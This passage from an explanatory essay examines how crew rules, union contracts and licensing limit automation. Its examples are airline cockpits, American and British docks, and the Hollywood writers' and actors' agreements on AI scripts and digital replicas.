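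The pilots' union, ALPA, fought two-person crews on the next generation of larger planes and threatened to stop flights nationwide. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force under John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the union agreed to accept its findings. The task force reported in July that two pilots could safely fly the new planes and that a third crew member would not make them safer. Planes with three people in the cockpit had no better accident record than those with two.

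Boeing had already built some of its new 767s with a flight engineer's station and converted them before delivery. The Australian airline Ansett still ordered 767s with a third seat because its unions insisted. Airlines kept flight engineers on planes designed for a crew of three until they retired the planes, which in some American fleets took until the 2000s. The job disappeared slowly, as the railroad fireman's had, so many flight engineers were able to finish their careers or retrain as pilots.

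American airline regulations now require at least two pilots on every flight, even in a plane that the regulator has certified for a single pilot. Private owners may fly certain small jets alone.

### What the second pilot does

An autopilot flies most of a normal flight, so the second pilot is mostly useful for monitoring and in emergencies. Airlines split the work between a pilot who flies and a pilot who monitors. The monitoring pilot reads checklists, handles the radio, compares the instruments with the plan, and speaks up when something looks wrong. Automated systems do some of these checks too, but a computer may carry out a wrong instruction exactly as entered, while another person can question whether it makes sense.

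Two crew members can divide the work in an emergency. When a US Airways jet lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds over New York in 2009, the captain flew the plane and talked to controllers while the first officer worked through the procedure for restarting the engines. They had about three and a half minutes before the plane reached the Hudson River.

The second pilot can also take over if the other is unable to fly. Australian investigators found that a pilot became incapacitated on about one in every 34,000 airline flights between 2010 and 2014, most often because of a stomach illness. Many cases were partial or brief. At that rate, there would be about a thousand cases a year on the world's roughly 35 million annual airline flights.

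Automation is getting closer to doing some of the second pilot's work. Since 2020 American regulators have certified a system for small planes that picks an airport, alerts controllers and lands if the pilot collapses. An airliner would need a version that works at a much larger scale, handles many kinds of failure and has safeguards against taking control from a healthy pilot.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two proposals. Under one, a single pilot would fly the whole trip. Under the other, two pilots would take off and land together, but during the cruise one would rest while the other flew alone for hours. The study, published in 2025, focused on the second proposal and concluded that, with current cockpit designs, it could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as today's practice.

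Most of the problems it identified came from human limitations. A lone pilot may become drowsy or fall ill without anyone noticing, has no one to catch errors, and must leave the controls unattended to use the toilet. A resting pilot may need many minutes after waking to think clearly. EASA has since turned to cockpit technology that would help two pilots and could later provide evidence for allowing one to fly alone.

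Even with two pilots aboard, one can be left alone in the cockpit. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. EASA then recommended that two crew members always stay in the cockpit, but a year later it let airlines decide whether to require this based on their own risk assessments.

### Why these rules hold

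Train and cockpit crews are easy to count. Dispatchers and airline schedulers know who is on duty, and colleagues would notice a missing crew member at once. Those colleagues usually belong to a union that wants the rule enforced, and a lone engineer gains little from hiding a conductor's absence. India's loom inspectors have no comparable help, because a power loom owner and his workers both gain from the forbidden cloth.

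The two rules differ more in who supports them. Freight railroads carry no passengers, so the main supporters of the train crew rule are unions, along with some firefighters and residents who fear a derailment. Airline passengers share the cockpit crew's risk and pay for the second pilot through their fares. If that pilot costs an airline $300 an hour and the plane carries 150 people, each passenger pays $2 an hour. Few would give up the second pilot to save that much, which may be why airlines seldom advertise the idea of flying with one pilot, though manufacturers have talked about it for years.

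The two industries could also lose business to different kinds of competitors. No foreign railroad can haul grain from Kansas to Chicago on its own tracks, but trucks can haul some of it. If trucking companies can remove their drivers while railroads must keep two people, freight may shift to the highways, where it causes more accidents per ton. The association of large railroads gave the FRA a study making this argument about costs. The size of the threat depends on how many states allow driverless trucks.

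Airlines compete across borders, and those from a country that allowed one pilot could offer cheaper flights. International standards prevent this for now. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, limits single-pilot flights at night or on instruments to small propeller planes with no more than nine passenger seats. A country may formally depart from a standard, but others can then refuse its planes. Unlike the imperial bans on ribbon looms, the agreement behind these standards covers nearly every place an airline would want to land.

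A crew requirement can remain in force while the work it protects shrinks. The federal train rule sets the number of crew members, but the second person need not ride in the cab with the engineer. BLET wants the law to name a certified engineer and a certified conductor, since a railroad could otherwise fill the second position with someone less qualified. The rule also exempts trains that an operator controls remotely.

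The next cut in airline crews may come during the cruise phase of long flights. A 14-hour flight usually carries four pilots, so that they can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls. If regulators let one pilot monitor the cruise alone, an airline might need only two or three pilots, and the plane would still take off with the two that the rule requires.

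## Dockworkers' agreements on containers and automated cranes

A union contract kept firemen on American diesel locomotives for decades, even though diesels had no fire to tend. In the same years, dockworkers' unions bargained over a much bigger loss of work, because shipping containers eliminated more than nine-tenths of the labor of loading a ship.

Before containers, gangs of dockworkers stowed cargo piece by piece. In 1954, researchers counted 194,582 separate bags, boxes, barrels and other items in the 5,000 tons of cargo loaded onto an ordinary freighter, the Warrior, in Brooklyn. Loading took about six days. With containers, workers at a factory or warehouse packed the goods into a steel box, and a crane lifted the box aboard in a couple of minutes. A dockworker moved about 1.7 tons an hour in the mid-1960s and about 30 tons an hour at a container terminal a few years later.

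Containers eliminated part of the dockworkers' job and moved another part away from the docks, because a depot twenty miles inland could pack them with cheaper labor.

An automation agreement is a union contract that bars a technology, or allows it in exchange for pay, staffing or job guarantees. Dockworkers' unions on the East and West Coasts of the United States signed very different agreements, while Britain relied on a law. Hollywood's writers and actors have since negotiated automation agreements about AI.

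### The West Coast sells its work rules

The West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, had built up rules that made extra work. The rules limited the weight of each sling load, fixed the size of gangs, and required longshoremen to handle cargo again after truck drivers had set it down on the dock. In October 1960 the union gave up most of these rules in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*, a contract with the employers' Pacific Maritime Association (PMA). The contract let employers change their methods and bring in machines without being forced to hire "unnecessary men."

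In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, which, with $1.5 million already collected, made a fund of $29 million. If the new methods left longshoremen short of work, the fund would top up their pay to the equivalent of a set number of hours a week, but it would not cover work lost to a slump in trade. The fund also paid for early retirement, which the union and employers could jointly make compulsory.

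The guarantee covered only men who already had full registration, so its cost would fall as they left, and it did not reserve their jobs for later workers. The union also kept some crew requirements. A gang handling ordinary cargo still needed at least eight men, plus a gang boss in some ports, and employers had to add two men to unload by hand or four to load. If members stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund.

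Mass unemployment did not follow, partly because the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. By 1966 the fund had $13 million left, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history. The union voted to give $1,200 to each of its 10,000 full-time longshoremen. A new agreement dropped the 35-hour pay guarantee and raised the retirement lump sum to $13,000, about $130,000 today.

The timing was bad for workers who were not about to retire. Over the next few years, container ships began crossing the Pacific to Asia, and Oakland's new cranes drew trade away from San Francisco's old piers. By 1971 the union was demanding a full week's work or a full week's pay, and more control over container packing. Its members struck for 134 days in all, and the settlement restored a pay guarantee.

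That guarantee still exists. Registered workers who meet certain conditions receive a weekly income when they cannot get full-time work, even if technology is the reason, according to a PMA fact sheet (2025). In 2008 the union also agreed to let employers automate whole terminals in exchange for better benefits.

PMA cites a study that found paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at non-automated ones between 2015 and 2021. This is weak evidence that automation creates work, because a terminal can gain hours by taking ships from its neighbor.

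The competing figures for Los Angeles and Long Beach are also weak evidence of automation's effect on jobs. S&P Global (2023) reported that the East Coast union showed its members a video claiming that automation had eliminated about 600 jobs there. The shipping company Maersk replied with employers' figures, in which the number of longshore workers at the two ports rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022. That count includes anyone who worked even one paid hour, and the period includes a pandemic boom in imports. Automation could have reduced the work per container while the number of containers rose.

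### The fifty-mile rule

The East and Gulf Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), tried to keep the packing work. In a 1959 settlement, New York's employers and the union let arbitrators decide what a shipping line should pay when people outside the union packed or unpacked a container away from the pier. In November 1960 the arbitrators set a royalty of 35 cents a ton on ordinary ships, 70 cents on partly converted ones, and $1 on ships with more space for containers. The union's arbitrator dissented from the amounts. The union's current *Master Contract* with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for the employers, still reprints the award.

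After a strike in 1968–69, the union also won its members the right to empty and repack certain containers at the pier. The rule covered containers packed within 50 miles of a port by anyone except the cargo owner's own employees, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *National Labor Relations Board v. ILA* (1980). The shipping line could avoid this by paying $1,000, nearly $9,000 in today's money, into a fund for surplus longshoremen.

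If a depot 20 miles from the pier packed goods from ten small exporters into one container, longshoremen could unpack it and put the same goods back in. The rule did not apply to a factory that filled a container with its own products, or to a depot 51 miles away.

The rules were written to prevent workarounds. A "qualified shipper" had to have a financial interest in the goods beyond transporting them, so a depot could not pose as the owner of its customers' cargo. Storing batches of containers elsewhere to get around the union counted as evasion. Containers belonging to a shipping line's affiliates counted as the line's own.

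Truckers and warehouse companies complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the rules took work from their employees. American law lets a union preserve its members' traditional work but forbids it to win them new work by pressuring an employer to cut off another company. The Board sided with the truckers. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Board had analyzed the case wrongly. The Court, in an opinion by Justice Marshall, sent the case back for the Board to decide whether the rules aimed to preserve work that longshoremen had done.

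The Board then approved much of the scheme but rejected its use against some truckers and traditional warehouses. It reasoned that containers had eliminated that particular dock work, so the union was trying to acquire new work. A federal appeals court refused to enforce this decision. The Supreme Court agreed in 1985, ruling that a union and its employers could lawfully agree to preserve work even if a machine had made it unnecessary.

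The rules then failed under a different law. The Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping lines, found that the lines' charges and practices for carrying out the rules discriminated unlawfully between customers, according to a Justice Department brief (1988). The union appealed again to the Supreme Court, which this time declined to hear the case. The current contract keeps the definitions and the ban on evasion but no longer contains the text of Rules 1 and 2, which governed who packed what.

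The reservation lasted about twenty years, much of it in litigation, while the royalty has lasted more than sixty. The original $1 a ton has never risen with prices, but the union has added other charges, and the main charges now total $5.60 a ton. The shipping line therefore pays $67 on a container holding 12 tons of goods. The money pays for yearly cash bonuses, health care and other benefits. A small part subsidizes the remaining depots where ILA members pack containers, to help those depots compete with cheaper ones nearby.

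Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the ILA collects 10 percent of royalty payments as dues but only 0.9 percent of ordinary pay. Employers used to keep half of the royalties above a tonnage limit. The latest contract ended this, which could bring workers at the busiest ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year. Because its dues rise with royalties, the union has a strong reason to want more containers, even if each one needs less labor.

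These measures did not preserve the number of jobs. New York had more than 30,000 longshoremen in the 1950s and fewer than 4,000 half a century later. From the 1960s the port's employers also guaranteed registered men a yearly income, and some collected it for years with little work to do. The people who kept their places did well, as the fully registered men had on the West Coast, but few of their children could get work on the docks.

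### Britain's register and the port outside it

British dock employers used to hire by the half day, with foremen picking men from a crowd at the gate. The National Dock Labour Scheme of 1947 aimed to end this practice. In the ports it listed, only registered dockers could do dock work, and only registered employers could hire them. Boards with equal numbers of union and employer members controlled the register and discipline, so an employer could not dismiss a docker without the union's consent.

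The scheme reserved work for registered dockers but did not ban any machines. An employer in a listed port could buy a container crane but could not easily lay off the men it replaced. After a national strike in 1972, registered dockers whose firm closed could expect a job with another employer in the port. Surviving firms therefore took on surplus workers from those that failed, which gave companies a good reason to invest elsewhere.

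Felixstowe, on the Suffolk coast, was the obvious place to handle containers without registered dockers. In 1947 its small dock was nearly derelict, and the government left it off the list of ports that had to use them. A grain merchant bought the dock in 1951, and in 1967 it opened one of Britain's first container terminals. By the 1980s Felixstowe was the country's biggest container port. Its dockers belonged to the same union as most registered dockers, but the port did not have to hire from the register.

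The scheme cannot explain all of Felixstowe's growth. The port lies close to Rotterdam and the main shipping lanes, and British trade was shifting toward Europe. Tilbury and Southampton also became large container ports, though they were in the scheme. Liverpool and the old docks of inner London were in worse positions for the new ships and would have lost business anyway. Still, the scheme raised costs at listed ports just as companies were choosing where to put their terminals, and those choices lasted for decades.

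Registered dockers, like the ILA, tried to extend the work reserved for them. In 1972 they picketed inland container depots, and a court jailed five of their leaders, who were freed within days as strikes spread. In 1976 the Labour government proposed reserving cargo work within five miles of the water for registered dockers. Parliament cut the distance to half a mile, and in 1978 the House of Commons rejected the scheme that would have put the half-mile limit into effect.

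The number of registered dockers fell from about 80,000 in the late 1940s to about 9,400 in 1989, when Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the scheme. Dockers struck, but the strike collapsed within weeks. The government offered up to £35,000, nearly £90,000 in today's money, to registered men who lost their jobs, and most of them left within three years. Like the West Coast longshoremen, they sold their rights, but the American union had sold its work rules before most of the containers came, while the British dockers were paid after nearly nine-tenths of the jobs had gone.

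### The 2025 contract

In October 2024 the ILA shut the East and Gulf Coast ports for three days. Its members returned to work after agreeing on wages, but the dispute over automation lasted until January. Nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved the contract, which covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. The contract runs until September 30, 2030.

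The top basic wage rises 62 percent in yearly steps, from $39 an hour to $63. New workers start at $27 (or $30 since October 2026) and reach the top rate after four qualifying years. Port executives quoted in *What Price for Labor Peace on the Docks?* (Bowman 2025) described the raise as catching up with West Coast pay. One said that shipping lines control the employers' vote and fear a strike that stops ships more than a wage bill they can pass on to customers.

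The contract forbids "fully-automated" terminals and container equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction." It also forbids remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large ones that load and unload ships. An employer who wants to introduce other new technology must notify the union and negotiate staffing with its local branch for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining issues, and after that an arbitrator decides. The union can delay a machine and raise its cost, but it cannot veto one that the contract doesn't ban.

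The machines in dispute were semi-automated yard cranes, which run on rails over long stacks of containers. The crane moves along the stack by itself. When it lifts a container on or off a truck, a worker in an office takes over by video, and one worker can handle several cranes. Under the contract, each new crane must have at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only a ship, local negotiators set the number.

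Reporters described this as one added job per crane. Labor Notes reported that the promise also covered cranes already in use, but under the final text those keep their existing staffing. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025) reported that the union president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protections against automation," while Fortune (2025) reported that ports had gained more freedom to modernize. On yard cranes, the employers' reading is closer to the text.

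### What an operator costs in Virginia

The Port of Virginia, around Norfolk, has used semi-automated yard cranes longer than any other American port. Its fleet has grown under increasingly strict contracts. The contract terms below come mostly from Angell's *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks* (2024), and the 2022 crane count comes from Maritime Professional's *Port of Virginia Orders Three More Rail-mounted Gantry Cranes* (2022).

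| Contract | Rule on technology | Semi-automated yard cranes in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | None | None yet, but planning began for the first terminal |
| 2004–2010 | Employers notify the union and work to limit job losses | 30 in 2007 |
| 2012–2018 | A joint committee studies the effect on workers | 56 after an expansion that began in 2016 |
| 2018–2024 | No full automation; semi-automated equipment only after agreement on staffing | 116 in 2022 |
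| 2024–2030 | One operator for each new crane when serving ships and trucks together | 152 planned for 2027 |

The ban on full automation has never applied to these cranes, because a person still controls part of each lift. The union has, however, been able to negotiate how many people the port must pay when it uses them.

That cost can be estimated from operators' pay. A full-time operator on the current top rate of $54 an hour earns about $112,000 a year before overtime, and one on $63 an hour would earn $131,000. Both figures fall within the $100,000 to $150,000 a year that *Reality Check* (LaRocco, 2025) gives for an added worker. The port is now installing 36 new cranes. If one operator could otherwise run three of them, the port would need 12 operators on a shift, but the contract requires 36 when the terminal is busy. At $125,000 each, the 24 extra operators would cost $3 million a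 year for one shift and $6 million for two.

The 36 cranes cost nearly $150 million, and the rebuilt part of the terminal will be able to handle 1.4 million containers a year (counted in 20-foot units). At full capacity, two shifts of extra operators would therefore add a little over $4 per unit. A shipping line would notice that, but sending a container across an ocean usually costs well over a thousand dollars. The extra cost seems unlikely to stop a port from buying cranes it needs for other reasons.

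The penalty for breaking the technology rules also works like a price. If an audit finds a terminal operator in violation, it must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, into the local royalty fund. In the example above, that is less than the cost of two shifts of extra operators. The union's stronger remedy is its right to withhold labor if the terminal operator refuses to acknowledge the violation.

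Virginia also exposed a gap in whom the contract binds. State law bars public agencies from bargaining with unions, so the Virginia Port Authority runs its terminals through a separate company, which is a member of USMX. In August 2025 the union sued the authority, complaining that the port was installing the new cranes without consulting the union. The authority replied that it did not have to recognize the contract because the company was the employer. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 on largely technical grounds, according to Chirls, in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*, and the union may refile it.

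Six more cranes reached Norfolk in November 2026, and the port expects to finish the project in spring 2027, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026). The port had bought the cranes in 2023, before the new staffing rule existed, so their arrival doesn't prove that the rule is cheap enough to ignore. Orders that ports place between now and 2030 will be better evidence.

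A statute could bind port owners who have not signed a union contract. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to discourage the automation of longshore jobs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, Bloomberg Government reported. West Coast employers therefore still have the right to automate that they bought in 2008.

### Do automated ports work faster?

Employers argue that American ports are slow because unions keep out machines. The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation, Efficiency* reports that the port of New York and New Jersey moves about 58 containers an hour, compared with 79 to 113 at some Asian ports, and blames union staffing rules for the difference.

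These figures probably describe the work on a whole ship, which depends on how many cranes serve it. If each crane lifts 28 containers an hour, two cranes move 56 and four move 112. Asian hubs tend to put more cranes on a ship because bigger ships exchange more containers there. Many of those containers go straight from one ship to another without waiting for a truck. Asian terminals also tend to work around the clock. American ports could match some of this without automation, although union contracts raise the price of night work.

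The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The consulting firm McKinsey, which has no obvious reason to favor dockworkers, reported in 2018 that automation had cut terminals' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but had also lowered their productivity by 7 to 15 percent.

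The World Bank's ranking of container ports, which measures how long ships spend in port, also supports this. In the 2023 edition, Los Angeles and Long Beach came near the bottom of about 400 ports, although they have the most automated terminals in the United States. Rotterdam, a pioneer of automation, was outside the top 50. Shanghai's Yangshan port, which has a large automated terminal, came first, but Salalah in Oman came second with people driving its yard cranes. The ranking cannot separate the effect of automation from the effects of traffic and location, so it does not show that automation slows ports down, but it does make it hard to blame the gap between American and foreign ports mainly on a lack of automation.

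Automation's clearer benefits are lower labor costs and denser storage. Semi-automated cranes can stack containers closer together, which matters to ports that have run out of land. LaRocco reports that an earlier $452 million rebuilding project at Norfolk raised the terminal's capacity by 46 percent on the same land.

Even this advantage varies between terminals. Angell reports that Maher Terminals in New Jersey moves more than 3 million containers a year on 450 acres with driver-operated machines. The nearby semi-automated terminal at Bayonne moves about a third as many on about a third of the land, so it moves no more per acre. Bayonne may have been running below capacity, however, and the cranes let it expand a great deal. A terminal manager in New Jersey told Angell there was "very little difference" in hours of labor per lift.

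If that manager is right, yard cranes would eliminate fewer jobs than the union fears, and a rule that adds operators makes the semi-automated terminal the more labor-intensive of the two. A port short of land might still buy the cranes, but one that wanted them mainly to save on wages would have little reason to.

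## Hollywood union contracts on AI writing and digital performers

The dockworkers' 2025 contract bans some machines by name. Hollywood's writers and actors won automation agreements after strikes in 2023 and renewed them in 2026, but those agreements let studios use AI for almost anything. They mostly set rules for consent, notice and payment.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors, stunt performers, announcers and others. Both negotiate with the AMPTP, which bargains for the major studios and streaming services.

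### What the writers won in 2023

The writers' strike began on May 2, 2023, and led to a tentative agreement on September 24, according to *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Under the contract, AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material," the contract's term for the scripts and other written work it covers.

This definition protects writers' fees. Suppose a first draft pays $100,000 and a rewrite pays $40,000. Without the definition, a studio could generate a draft for almost nothing, hire a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate, and save $60,000. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page for members, explains that the studio must treat that person as the script's first writer, so it owes $100,000 and saves nothing in fees. The same rule protects the writer's screen credit and "separated rights," such as the right to turn the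 script into a book or play.

A company also cannot require a writer to use AI, and it must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. The disclosure rule extends to script notes, according to the WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*.

The Washington Examiner's *Hollywood writers gain protections from artificial intelligence replacements* (2023) reported that the guild had convinced Hollywood not to use generative AI to produce or modify scripts. The terms the guild listed don't go that far. A studio may use AI to generate many plots, and an executive may describe the best one to a writer in conversation. The terms also don't stop a studio from filming an AI-generated script, but American copyright law protects only human authorship, so the studio might be unable to stop others from copying the text.

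Writers may use AI if the company agrees and they follow its policies. A studio cannot require a writer to use a chatbot, but it can set a deadline that the writer could not meet without one. If AI let writers finish in half the time, studios could employ them for fewer weeks without breaking any of these terms.

The contract also did not settle whether companies may train AI on scripts. The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* explains that both sides reserved their rights because the law was uncertain. The WGA maintains that it may challenge such training under the contract or other law.

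The strongest protection for writers' jobs may be a clause outside the AI article. On many series, the studio must employ at least two writers during production in addition to the showrunner (the head writer who runs the series). A studio can't meet this crew requirement with software, because software isn't a writer.

### What the actors won in 2023

The actors struck for 118 days. Their contract distinguishes digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness, from synthetic performers, which look like real people but are not recognizable as anyone in particular.

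A studio must give an actor 48 hours' notice and get clear consent before scanning them for a replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023). It must also pay the actor for the days they would have worked if it uses the replica in the same film. If an actor earns $1,200 a day and a scene would have taken three days, the studio owes $3,600, so it can save on sets and travel but not on that actor's wages.

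However, the studio needs no further consent if the scene remains substantially as scripted or performed, and it owes nothing extra to some highly paid actors on flat fees. To use a replica in another project, the studio must get new consent and pay at least the minimum daily rate. SAG-AFTRA told members in *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) that the studio still owns the replica.

The 2023 terms for synthetic performers were weaker. A studio that wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any." It did not need the union's agreement, and an arbitrator could award only money. The terms did not apply to non-human characters.

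An actor can refuse to be copied, but the union had no veto over synthetic performers. It probably could not have won a ban on them. A ban would also have divided the members, because some actors want to license their replicas.

SAG-AFTRA did get a set price for synthetic performers in its 2025 commercials contract. If one appears in a commercial alongside a human in a leading role, the producer pays 1.5 session fees (the payment for a day's shoot) plus pension and health contributions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Human actors also earn fees each time a commercial runs or for each period of use. For a synthetic performer, the producer seems to owe contributions on those fees but not the fees themselves, so a synthetic performer could still be cheaper in a commercial that airs for months.

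### The contracts of 2026

Both unions signed four-year contracts in 2026 instead of the usual three-year ones. The studios proposed the longer term for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The unions are therefore bound by the current AI terms until mid-2030.

The writers kept their existing AI terms and gained little more, since their main concern was their health fund. A new clause requires companies to tell the guild when they license scripts for AI training (WGA, 2026). It applies only if the licensee is an unaffiliated company that pays for the license and is training a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trains its own model on its own scripts does not have to notify the guild. After receiving a notice, the guild can ask for a meeting about payment for writers, "if any."

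The actors got more. The AMPTP announced their deal on May 2, and its *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) gave the dates and scope but no AI terms. The fullest account is the union's summary, which the Association of Talent Agents reprinted in *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). More than 90 percent of voters approved the contract, but only about 19 percent of eligible members voted, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

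| Situation | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Studio builds a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan | Coverage unclear | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Studio uses a replica that it did not make | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the daily minimum, and residuals (payments for reuse) |
| Studio uses a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
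| Studio uses a replica during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented | Barred where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Studio uses a synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Notice, bargaining on a strict schedule, and proof of "significant additional value" |

Before the talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that a studio using a synthetic performer pay a union fund what a human would have earned. The proposal was nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studio sources said it was a nonstarter because studio use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

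The studios declared that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that the comparison with replicas rules out most uses, since synthetic performers and replicas can do much the same things, and a union member must consent to a replica and be paid for it.

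That argument depends on how arbitrators interpret "value to the motion picture," which the contract does not define. The phrase suggests something viewers would notice, but the producer of a small film might argue that it could not afford to make the film any other way.

The threat of larger damages may matter more. Suppose a human actor would cost $100,000, a synthetic performer costs $10,000, and the studio has an even chance of losing in arbitration. If damages equal the human's pay, the expected cost of using the synthetic performer is $10,000 plus half of $100,000, or $60,000, which is still cheaper than hiring the actor. The new contract lets the union seek more than the human's pay. If the award were $300,000, the expected cost would rise to $160,000 and hiring the actor would be cheaper. Nobody knows what arbitrators will award, and Crabtree-Ireland considers that uncertainty a deterrent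 in itself. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which a production would have to fit into its schedule.

### How anyone would know

A finished script seldom shows whether its writer used AI, and AI-detection software is a poor basis for an accusation. Suppose studios give writers 1,000 documents in a year, of which 50 contain undisclosed AI text, and a detector flags 80 percent of those but also 2 percent of the human ones. It would flag 40 documents correctly and 19 wrongly, so about a third of the accusations would be false. Light editing of the AI text would make the detector less accurate.

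Better evidence would come from dated drafts, emails and records of AI accounts. The 2026 contract preserves the guild's right under labor law to seek information it needs to enforce the AI terms, but the guild has to suspect something before it can ask. The guild relies on members to report AI material or requests to use AI. A writer who receives a disguised machine draft has a reason to complain, because the rewrite rate is lower, but may also want the studio's next job. If a writer secretly uses a chatbot, the studio gets its script and the writer saves time, so neither has much reason to look into it.

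Breaches involving actors are easier to spot because the performance is on the screen. Actors can recognize their own faces, and a speaking character with no performer on the payroll would raise questions, though a digital face in a crowd scene or a few altered words might not. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA was still only talking to companies that offered technology for tracking replicas.

Unions and employers usually handle grievances and arbitrations privately, so outsiders can't count the AI complaints under these contracts. The best-known public dispute concerned the video game Fortnite, which in May 2025 introduced a Darth Vader who answered players in an AI-generated voice. Before he died, James Earl Jones, the character's original voice, had signed a deal that let a company use his old recordings this way, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader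 In Fortnite*.

SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of the game's owner, Epic Games. The union alleged that the company had replaced actors' work without notice or bargaining, according to the Associated Press' *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over use of AI*. In its statement, the union welcomed replicas that members and their estates control, but pointed out that other actors, who did not benefit from Jones's consent, had previously imitated Vader's voice in games.

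The union withdrew the charge in July 2025, according to the website Gaming Amigos. In April 2026 Epic unveiled a feature that lets people who build their own Fortnite games add characters that converse using AI, Carcasole reports. Any delay the charge caused was therefore short. The case is only weak evidence about the film contracts, since games have their own agreement. That agreement was renewed after an 11-month strike by more than 2,500 performers, according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA Members Vote In Favor Of Deal*, and it now requires consent and disclosure for replicas.

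The studios say they were not yet using synthetic performers in May 2026, before the stricter terms applied, so their apparent restraint is also weak evidence of the contract's effect.

### Work outside the contracts

These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and sending a film across a border costs almost nothing. A British company created the digital performer Tilly Norwood. In the brush example, a town could protect its workers if transport was expensive enough, but Hollywood's unions don't have that protection.

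SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for producers who have not signed its contracts, so a producer who wants well-known actors has to sign. Synthetic performers weaken this leverage, because a producer who uses only them needs no union members. The big studios will probably keep signing as long as audiences pay to see stars, but makers of advertisements, low-budget serials and online video depend on stars much less.

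Major studios that make micro-dramas, which are serials in very short episodes for phones, can now negotiate pay with each actor individually, and many of the usual contract terms do not apply. The 2026 contract lets the union request talks once studios make micro-dramas on more than an experimental basis. If the talks fail, the union may publish recommendations for actors to consider when they negotiate individually.

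Production was also leaving the United States for reasons other than AI, such as foreign tax incentives. In June 2026 SAG-AFTRA persuaded the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, to back federal tax incentives for filming in the United States, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026).

### What the job numbers can show

Hollywood employment fell sharply after the 2023 strikes, but most of the early fall had causes other than AI. The WGA counted 42 percent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before. The season included months of strikes, and streaming services were cutting back after years of heavy spending. AI could not yet write a usable series. In its summary of the 2026 contract, the WGA blamed "industry contraction" for the job losses and gave no figure for AI.

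Later figures will be harder to interpret. One approach is to separate the number of shows from the number of writers on each. Suppose studios make 100 shows with eight writers each, and a few years later make 70 shows with seven. Writing jobs fall from 800 to 490, a loss of 310. The drop in the number of shows accounts for 240 of the lost jobs, and having one fewer writer on each remaining show accounts for the other 70. Job losses from AI that helps writers work faster would mostly be among those 70. But this split may not isolate AI's effect, because studios were shrinking writing staffs before chatbots existed, and AI video that draws viewers away from television could reduce the number of shows.

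Researchers could also compare jobs that AI threatens, such as dubbing, with jobs on the same productions that it does not, such as rigging lights. Both would shrink if studios made fewer shows, so a larger fall in the threatened jobs would point to AI. To estimate how many jobs the union contracts had saved, researchers would instead need to compare covered performers with similar performers who were not covered. The obvious candidates work on non-union productions, which may be gaining work that the contracts drive away from union ones.

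## Licenses that keep machines out of therapy and law

Hollywood's contracts bind only the companies that sign them, but licensing laws for work such as treating illness or giving legal advice bind everyone in a state, and no machine can get a license. Most of these laws are older than computers. Legislators wrote them with quacks and impostors in mind, but the wording excludes machines too. Rinehart estimates that about a fifth of American jobs require formal certification.

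Some licensing laws protect only a title, so anyone may do the work but only a license holder may use the name. Others restrict the work itself, and the laws for doctors and lawyers generally do both. The difference matters for AI because a company can fairly easily stop its chatbot from claiming to be a doctor, but stopping it from discussing a rash is much harder, and most users wouldn't want that.

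### What licensing does to pay, prices and quality

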